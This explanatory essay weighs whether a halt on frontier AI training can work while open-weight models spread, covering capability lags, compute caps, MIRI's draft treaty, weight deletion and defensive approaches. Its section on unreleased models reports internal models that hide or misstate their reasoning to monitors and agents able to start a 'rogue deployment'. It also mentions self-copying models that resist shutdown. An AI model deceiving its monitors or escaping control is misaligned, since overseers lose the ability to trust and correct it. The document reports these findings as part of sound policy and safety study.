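# Stopping the AI frontier versus stopping the spread of existing capabilities

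## The proliferation objection and the reply to it

An AI halt is an enforced stop to training AI systems beyond a set limit. In most versions, people keep using the systems they already have. The researchers and campaigners who propose it fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Critics object to the cost and politics of a halt, and also argue that it could not work because AI is software, which spreads and cannot be recalled. Advocates reply that a halt only has to prevent the training of stronger models, which takes so many specialised chips that governments could find them.

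A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes the weights, and inference is running the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access, so these are called closed models. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability yet reached. In the measurements below, it is the level of the best publicly available model, excluding any that companies have not released. Proliferation is the spread of an existing capability to more people, companies or states.

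### How fast capabilities spread

The most recent measurement is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days since a public closed model first matched each major open-weight release's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Gaps for older releases fall in much the same range, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

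Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for that model's predecessor, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. These figures count only public models. Raschka points out that the companies behind the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

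### The objection

The strongest version of the objection that the evidence supports is that a downloadable model will probably match today's best closed model within about half a year. Soon after that, a model this capable may not need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes a 2025 result that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. By then thousands of people hold copies, in countries with different laws and on different makes of chip. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own hardware, so cutting off the supply of American chips would not stop people from using it.

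Keeping a model closed does not fully solve the problem either. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that favours a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

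A halt in one country also removes the careful developers and leaves the rest. Advocates of a halt concede much of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would likely last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Judging by Kimi's lag in December 2026, the six-month estimate now looks generous.

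If all this is right, governments would do better to drop the idea of a halt, build defences and adapt, as they do with most dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues think this approach would fail for sufficiently advanced AI. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, there would probably be a period when AI systems can attack infrastructure that is not yet hardened. This argument is stronger for future models than for existing ones, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, defence is the main option left.

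### Two different aims

The objection conflates stopping the spread of an existing model with stopping anyone from creating a model stronger than any that exists. The facts about copying nearly rule out the first aim for open-weight models, but they have much less bearing on the second. If every government gave up on recalling Kimi K3.1 Pro, people would keep copying it and finding new uses for it, some of them harmful, but the copying would not make the model stronger.

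The three-month lag is mostly the time Moonshot took, using its own chips, to train a model that scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot did not obtain a copy of Fable, so the lag figures don't measure how fast frontier models leak. A halt that covered Moonshot would also stop it from training the next such model. The lag would look very different if nobody could legally train past a set limit and the limit held.

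But not all of this training starts from scratch. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Post-training is further training of a finished base model to improve its skills or behaviour, and Moonshot used substantially more computation for it this time. Anyone with enough chips can download K3 and try the same thing. A halt that limited only the training of new base models would therefore leave a large loophole.

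The lag between the leaders and the followers doesn't show how much the followers depend on the leaders. If open-weight developers keep up largely by learning from the outputs and published methods of the frontier companies, a halt at the frontier would slow them too. If they could manage on their own, they would pass the halted companies within months. Which is true matters less for the design of a halt than one might expect, because the rule has to bind the followers in either case. The objection is still a good argument against a pause by one company or one country. Scher and colleagues accept it as such, and defend a halt that reaches every country instead.

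### Why training is easier to control than use

A worldwide rule is only useful if someone can enforce it, and here the reply relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but then runs on a single cluster of only a few. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

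Kimi K3 is a large example, with weights that take up about 1.56 terabytes. The cloud company Lambda serves it on 16 GPUs, and NVIDIA's instructions also specify 16, either GB200s or GB300s. That is more than a hobbyist owns, but a mid-sized company could buy or rent them.

Some arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP, while FLOP/s is the speed of the hardware. A common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion operations per second. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. On one H100 at full speed, that comes to

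2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or some 670 years. Sixteen H100s would need 42 years, and 10,000 would need about 25 days. Real training runs reach perhaps half of full speed, so all of these times roughly double. A violator with sixteen chips cannot make up for the shortage by being patient.

Running a model takes far less computation than training one. For each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces, a model performs very roughly two operations per active parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which an H100 chip could in principle perform in a fraction of a millisecond. The owner needs many chips mainly because the whole file has to fit in their memory. Serving millions of customers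 takes enormous data centres, but running one copy for a bad purpose does not.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, which supports both sides. As the critics say, nobody can contain a model once its weights are out, because running it takes so little compute. But a government that wants to prevent a stronger model only has to watch places with thousands of chips, and can ignore most of the world's computers.

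However, better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's total, and it scores far higher on Epoch's capability index (148 against 126). The sixteen H100s that would need 42 years to train GPT-4 could train Kimi K2.5 in under 12. A fixed limit on training computation therefore allows stronger models every year.

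### The argument in four premises

Advocates seldom lay the reply out formally. Reconstructed from their proposals, it has four premises.

1. The models now in circulation can stay there.
2. Going dangerously beyond them takes a very large training run.
3. Governments can find and control the chips that such runs require.
4. Governments can lower the compute cap as fast as training becomes more efficient.

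A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation one training run may use, or on how much computing power anyone may hold in one place. If all four premises are true, a halt can work even though nobody can withdraw existing models. The premises don't address whether a halt would be worthwhile.

Premise 1 relies on a broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett applies the term to a model that could cause catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, or one that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is harmless as released can still meet this definition. If even one model in circulation meets it, control over training comes too late. Governments would then also have to supervise inference, down to clusters of a few chips, and Barnett thinks that may be prohibitively difficult.

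Premise 2, the claim about large runs, can fail without anyone breaking a rule, either through post-training or because people get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Barnett says the effectiveness of training limits depends on two conditions: that advanced models need large, monitored clusters, and that whatever people can train below the limit stays harmless. The first condition involves methods as well as chips, so chip tracking alone cannot secure it.

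Premises 3 and 4 also work against each other. A government can keep lowering the cap, but each reduction makes smaller clusters matter, and these are more numerous and easier to hide. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no cap would help. For this reason, most serious versions of the proposal also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, a measure that even the people proposing it dislike. Premise 4 is therefore partly a claim about how fast the science moves and whether governments can slow it.

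### Where the idea came from

The idea of a moving ceiling predates the open-weight models that now make the objection pressing. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, to be lowered over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He also wanted to shut down the large GPU clusters. That would have ended much of the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, so his proposal was much broader than the present reply.

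Later the same year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, turned the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023). He proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" that member states would review at least once a year, explicitly because dangerous systems will need less computation over time. In addition to the limit on training, the draft's second article would ban the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the threshold. Read literally, that covers GPT-4, which took about twenty times as much computation as the proposed cap allowed. A company can switch off a closed model if the law requires it, but nobody can switch off a model stored on thousands of private drives, so Miotti's version is open to the proliferation objection in a way that a limit on training alone is not.

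The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked governments to pause the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4. It proposed limits on the number of parameters, the computation used in training and the expected capabilities, and the pause would apply to a model that crossed any one of these limits. Existing models could stay, subject to controls on deployment. The group relied on there being few companies that make AI chips, and it warned that a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware.

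Two years later, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three times as many parameters as PauseAI's limit allows. This does not refute the reply, because advocates can raise the limit to cover whatever models exist when a halt begins. But the reply gets harder to defend each time they raise it. In 2024, premise 1 required GPT-4 and its peers to be safe to leave in circulation, and it now has to cover far stronger models.

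### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed version of the proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. A precursor is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The precursor closes the post-training gap by defining any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which falls under a separate cap ten times lower than the general one. The MIRI agreement also sets a lower cap for post-training.

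The agreement is meant to start with the United States and China, with other countries joining later. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, initially just these two states, that decides by unanimous consent, and a technical body that does the daily work. Small training runs need no permission. Medium ones need a report with code and data, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who can watch the run while the technical body can pause it. Large ones are illegal. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the size thresholds for up to thirty days without the Council's consent, which is how the agreement addresses premise 4.

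Most of the agreement's provisions concern hardware because, according to MIRI, software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. AI chips, by contrast, pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines for making them. Under the agreement, states would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, monitor the chip factories and track each new chip. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Later they might rely more on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report or limit where and how someone uses it. So the agreement does contain a non-proliferation policy, with export controls and measures against smuggling, but it covers chips and the equipment for making them and includes no plan to retrieve models.

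Other articles restrict research, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections at short notice. A state that receives an inquiry about a suspected violation has five days to respond. Penalties begin with sanctions and similar pressure. If other methods fail, they can extend to narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. A member can leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure it leaves without the means to build superintelligence.

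In November 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect then, but said that the political will did not exist. They accepted that, because the chips keep running, a state that openly broke the agreement might have a short breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from permitted capabilities to dangerous ones. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend that to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips and factories so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes sense only if existing AI is safe to use. They write that if a trained model could already cause catastrophic harm through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures than the ones they drafted.

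## Whether existing models can be left in circulation

Premise 1 holds that today's models can stay in circulation. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model offers a way to test it. Taken apart, the definition has four conditions, and a model needs to meet only one:

1. It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
2. It can substantially help someone develop a model that can.
3. Someone could modify it so that it can cause such harm.
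4. Someone could modify it so that it can help develop such a model.

A model that would be useless to a terrorist can still meet conditions 2 and 4. If it is good at AI research, it might find ways to train models with less computation, and somebody could then build a dangerous model without exceeding the legal limit. Conditions 3 and 4 matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them. To clear such a model, an evaluator has to estimate what the most skilled and best-funded user could turn it into, and tests of the published version aren't enough to determine this.

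Any coding assistant helps AI researchers a little, and Barnett's definition gives no numerical threshold for how much help is substantial. Later in the paper he uses a stricter wording, which covers models that can automate AI research well enough to lead to a directly dangerous model. Some current models may meet only the looser wording. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model has reached this point, and that governments may find out only after it has.

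### Why one dangerous model is enough

Suppose a single open-weight model meets the definition. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has more memory, 141 gigabytes, so sixteen H200s stay within the limit and hold about 2.3 terabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so someone could run K3 on such a cluster legally and without being monitored. The agreement is meant to allow this, as long as K3 is safe.

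If K3 were not safe, inspectors would have to reach every cluster of that size, and smaller clusters for smaller models. Barnett writes that they could look there for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that the chips run only approved models.

Deleting a model would not prove that no copies remain. If the model is closed, its developer could wipe every disk and hand over tamper-proof logs of the whole training run, but a rival government could still suspect that someone had extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical signals that a chip gives off. Barnett points out that such an attack would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Inspectors who arrive after training also cannot rule out that someone took a copy before they came. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners,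 the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to prove that they had done so.

For this reason, Barnett thinks that training such a model should at least trigger monitoring of everything its developer runs, along with lasting surveillance for leaks. For models that can copy themselves to new servers and resist being shut down, he cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

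In August 2026 Barnett wrote, without giving an argument, that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, and his plan lets people keep running them for that reason. Whether the claim is true depends on the model, because companies differ in how much control they keep over their models.

### Open-weight models

The most direct evidence on open-weight models concerns cyber attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. These ranges have stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

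Only a few months earlier, Moonshot's models had looked much weaker. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 and K3.1 Pro took different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, a kind of change that Barnett's conditions about modification cover. An evaluator who cleared K3 in July because of its low score would have cleared a model that further post-training made much better at cyberattacks.

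Breaking into a simulated network falls short of catastrophic harm, such as disabling a country's power supply, and the results don't show that K3.1 Pro could cause harm on that scale. But they do show that anyone with the hardware can now run a model capable of hacking, without any company monitoring how it is used.

Safety training protects an open-weight model less than a closed one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an American open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, so about one in nine gets through even before anyone tampers with the model. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards from a released model altogether.

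The evidence on biology is thinner and more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models are better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. It estimated that open models lag frontier models by four to eight months. If the lag is similar in biology, people can now download models with these skills.

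Whether that lets anyone make a weapon is a separate question, which the usual tests answer poorly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods. Evaluators can run automated tests, such as 322 questions on practical virology that PhD-level virologists wrote. They can ask experts to probe the model. Or they can run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Automated tests are cheap and repeatable but don't capture the trial and error of real laboratory work. Uplift trials come closest to measuring what a government needs to know. The paper calls the field methodologically immature and says that evaluators often don't explain how they did their assessments.

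The claim that open-weight models are safe to leave in circulation rests on a lack of proof that they are dangerous, which is weak support for such an important premise. If a later trial showed that K3.1 Pro gives novices serious help with a pathogen, governments would have to choose between controlling inference on small clusters and defending against misuse.

### Closed models

The companies that sell access to closed models run their own biological tests and set their own thresholds. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, summarises some of their results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons, but it remains below Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns help to experts and the creation of novel weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini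 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert level. Google took precautions with both models.

These thresholds don't exactly match Barnett's conditions. An attack with a known pathogen could kill many people, so a model below Anthropic's higher threshold might still meet condition 1. "Could plausibly help" is also a much weaker claim than "can cause". The results are consistent with a range of views, from mild concern to the view that we have already crossed the line.

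Closed models are the easiest case for a halt. The developer can block accounts, filter requests and watch for patterns of misuse, and a government can order the developer to switch the model off. None of this requires inspecting small clusters. The control lasts as long as nobody steals the weights and no open-weight developer releases an equally capable model. A halt that also bound open-weight developers would largely prevent such a release, but the weights could still be stolen.

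### Models that speed up AI research

The evidence has changed fastest on conditions 2 and 4. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

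The estimate is loose. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

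A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Better methods are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

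pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment computing power).

A company needs four to nine times the labour to double or triple the pace with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about ten times today, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The same formula suggests why a leaked copy of such a model would be less useful than the model inside Anthropic. Suppose a group has the model and as many good researchers as Anthropic, but one hundredth of the computing power for experiments. Its pace would be √(10 × 0.01), or about 0.3 times Anthropic's pace before AI helped. A real group would be slower still, because it would have fewer researchers and would need some of its chips to run the AI. This estimate is rough, and it would be too low if experiments needing little computing power turned out to be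 enough for important discoveries. But it suggests that the danger of a research model depends on who runs it and with how much hardware, which a test of the model alone would miss. The risk from open-weight research models is that thousands of groups can try, and one that succeeds can publish the method for everyone.

If AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, its help is substantial on any ordinary reading, and these models meet condition 2. Barnett's stricter wording is harder to meet. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

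Anthropic's own threshold is met when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

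If open-weight developers keep to their usual lag, models with research skills similar to those of the July models could be available to download some time in 2027. METR also tested public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are getting harder to measure as they grow. A government that waits for a clear sign that open-weight models have met condition 2 may therefore not get one.

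### Unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released their strongest models, which are also the hardest to call safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the models safely.

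Most of these accounts are anonymous, and the people giving them disagree. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Mills notes that the internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in nearly every field. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

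METR had reached a related conclusion earlier in the year, with better access. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents running inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment is well short of catastrophe, but it is one of the early steps that Barnett's self-copying model would have to take.

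A halt that stops training but leaves "existing models" in use could protect these models too. The companies would keep them and could run them continuously on AI research, using all the chips no longer needed for training. Mills reports the option of reserving the strongest models for use inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use keeps the models away from criminals, but it puts them where they can do the most to speed up AI research.

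The premise holds up better if it covers only released models. Unreleased models would then need separate rules. Unlike with Kimi, only a handful of known companies hold the weights, so a government could require monitoring of everything those companies run, as Barnett proposes for dangerous models, and forbid the use of unreleased models for AI research. That would be intrusive, but far easier than monitoring every cluster of sixteen chips in the world.

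### The proposal to destroy existing weights

In its 2025 explanation of the compute limits in its draft agreement, MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but that they might be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of AI speeding up work inside the companies. MIRI thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research by itself within a couple of years. It hoped that the unacceptable level of capability was above that of the best existing model, but said it didn't know how far above.

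By September 2026 at least one supporter of a pause had concluded that campaigners could no longer say a pause need only control future models. The supporter thought OpenAI's GPT-6 probably could not fully automate AI research, but would greatly speed up anyone trying to do so, leaving governments less time to catch a violator. The supporter therefore proposed destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5.1. The supporter called this a gut instinct, and tests of the models might not bear it out. METR's findings two months later make the proposal look more reasonable than it did at the time.

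Destroying weights can push the world's starting point back only as far as the best open-weight model, as the proposal acknowledged. That limit can move quickly. On 4 November, less than two months after the proposal appeared, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which equals Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. If Anthropic had deleted Fable 5.1 in September, the world would have gone without that level of general capability for only weeks. Deletion might have achieved a little more, because an index score is an average and Fable may still be better at AI research in particular. It would achieve much more for models that no other developer has matched, most of which are unreleased.

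Deletion is also hard to verify. If the United States ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to destroy their best weights, China could not confirm that they had, which makes deletion a weak concession to offer a rival. It can still reduce risk, because once the known copies are gone, employees can't run the model for research and thieves have fewer places to steal it from. A government could instead order the weights kept in secure storage, which would preserve the option of using them later but leave the risk of theft.

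Deletion also makes it harder to win support for a halt. Barnett argues that letting people continue to use existing models limits the material losses and political difficulty of restraint. Companies would accept a ban on training the next model more readily than the destruction of one their customers already rely on. This is less of an obstacle for unreleased models, which have no customers yet.

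### What a halt leaves to defence

No halt stops people from misusing models they have already downloaded. Criminals will keep running K3.1 Pro with its safeguards removed, and they will get better at using it. The critics who tell governments to adapt are right about these models.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A new capability is expensive at first, and only a few companies have it, but it gets cheaper and becomes widely available within months or years. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, because trying to stop the spread would probably fail and would need oppressive controls.

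Toner's buffer is now quite short. Defenders had about five months between the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and early November, when anyone could download a model of similar cyber ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A bank might repair its most important systems in that time, but a hospital that runs old equipment on software nobody maintains probably can't.

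A halt would not restore the buffer for capabilities that are already public, which has run out, but it would stop new buffers from starting. At present, once defenders have prepared for one generation of models, they face the next. If the frontier were fixed, they could find out what the existing models can do and work through the weaknesses in order. Capabilities would still advance as people made small improvements to released models, but much more slowly than they do now.

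Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, combines the two ideas. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence rather than slowing technology in general. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software that is much harder to break into. These protect people without anyone having to decide who can be trusted with a dangerous tool.

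Buterin thought defence might sometimes arrive too late. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he wrote that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, he would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. Such a cut would be more drastic than MIRI's agreement in one respect, because chips that are switched off can't run existing models either, and defenders would lose most of their computing power too. But it would be much shorter than the halt MIRI wants, which could last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

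Scher and colleagues cite Buterin's first essay among the alternatives to a halt, but do not think defence is enough. They expect that, besides biological weapons, superintelligence might produce entirely new kinds of threat, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one dangerous technology will be too hard to defend against. This becomes more likely as the number of such technologies grows. If ten appeared, and each had an independent 95% chance of a workable defence, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one had none. A defender of d/acc could reply that the chances are not independent, since a society that prepares well for one threat is likely to prepare well for others, and that a failed defence does not always mean a catastrophe.

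Buterin and the MIRI agreement differ mostly over models that don't exist yet, since both rely on defence against the misuse of K3.1 Pro. Buterin also accepts that defence may need a pause. The remaining disagreement is over how long the pause should last and whether defence could ever be enough against superintelligence.

### Whether a halt would weaken the defenders

Critics can object that a halt takes away the defenders' best tool. A software company with access to the newest closed model can look for flaws in its own code months before criminals have a model that would find them. It has this lead because developers keep training more capable models. If training stops, the flaws that the next model would have found stay in the code.

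But a halt also stops the attackers from catching up. If it binds open-weight developers, the closed models now ahead of K3.1 Pro will stay ahead, and their owners can choose whom to serve. Defenders would have years to use an advantage that now lasts about half a year. The rule has to hold followers at their current level, because they would eliminate this advantage if they were allowed to train up to the level of the current leader.

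Deleting the strongest weights would immediately end defenders' advantage over attackers. Without GPT-6 and Mythos, a hospital and its attackers would both be using something like K3.1 Pro. Supporters of the September proposal have to weigh this loss against the gain from slowing AI research, and the answer may differ from model to model. The case for deletion is weak for a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at AI research.

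The objection is weaker in biology. Better models might speed up vaccine design, but many of the measures that would protect people from an engineered virus, such as ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, depend more on money and people to build them than on intelligence. MIRI's agreement would also allow narrow AI systems built for a particular use, so researchers could keep developing some defensive tools during the ban on general systems.

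The objection is strongest if somebody cheats. A flaw that only a more advanced model could find becomes urgent only once somebody has such a model. A country that secretly trained one could use it to search everyone else's systems for flaws that the defenders' frozen models had missed.

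## Progress without a large training run

Premise 2 is that going dangerously beyond today's models takes a very large training run. But models often improve with little or no new training. Developers train a finished model further, teach it skills copied from a better model, give it tools, or let it reason for longer. They can also split a large run across many small sites.

Much of the progress possible without a large training run helps weaker developers catch up, which a halt on the frontier allows. The halt fails only if someone can get well past the best existing models while keeping every training run under the compute cap. The MIRI agreement sets that cap at 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ FLOP for post-training an existing one.

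### Post-training

In one kind of post-training, the developer shows a model examples of good answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a large gain from reinforcement learning. The company's models V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%, about as many as OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

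Scher and colleagues estimate V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference between two rounded estimates is crude, but it suggests that DeepSeek's extra training used well over 10²³ FLOP. The agreement would probably have prohibited that training.

R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each brought an open-weight developer closer to the leaders, but not ahead of them. But the owner of the leading model can post-train it too, and any improvement advances the frontier.

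According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were downloadable. They set the separate limit on post-training to prevent large modifications to these models. If the only cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could take the best of these models and train it further with as much computation as the agreement allows for a new model.

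Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, the lower limit allows

10²³ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or 160 billion. That should be plenty for adapting the model to a profession or a language, but it is only about 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3.

The hardware limit does little to help enforce this rule. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep unmonitored, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same speed, they would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce this rule than to police the training of new models.

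Governments would also have to decide which computation counts toward a limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect post-trained with the help of more than 800 scattered machines. Generating the model's attempts took four times as much computation as updating its weights, so a limit that counted only the updates would miss four-fifths of the total. The draft also sets its limit per run, which would do little to restrict a developer who post-trains the same model repeatedly unless the runs are counted together.

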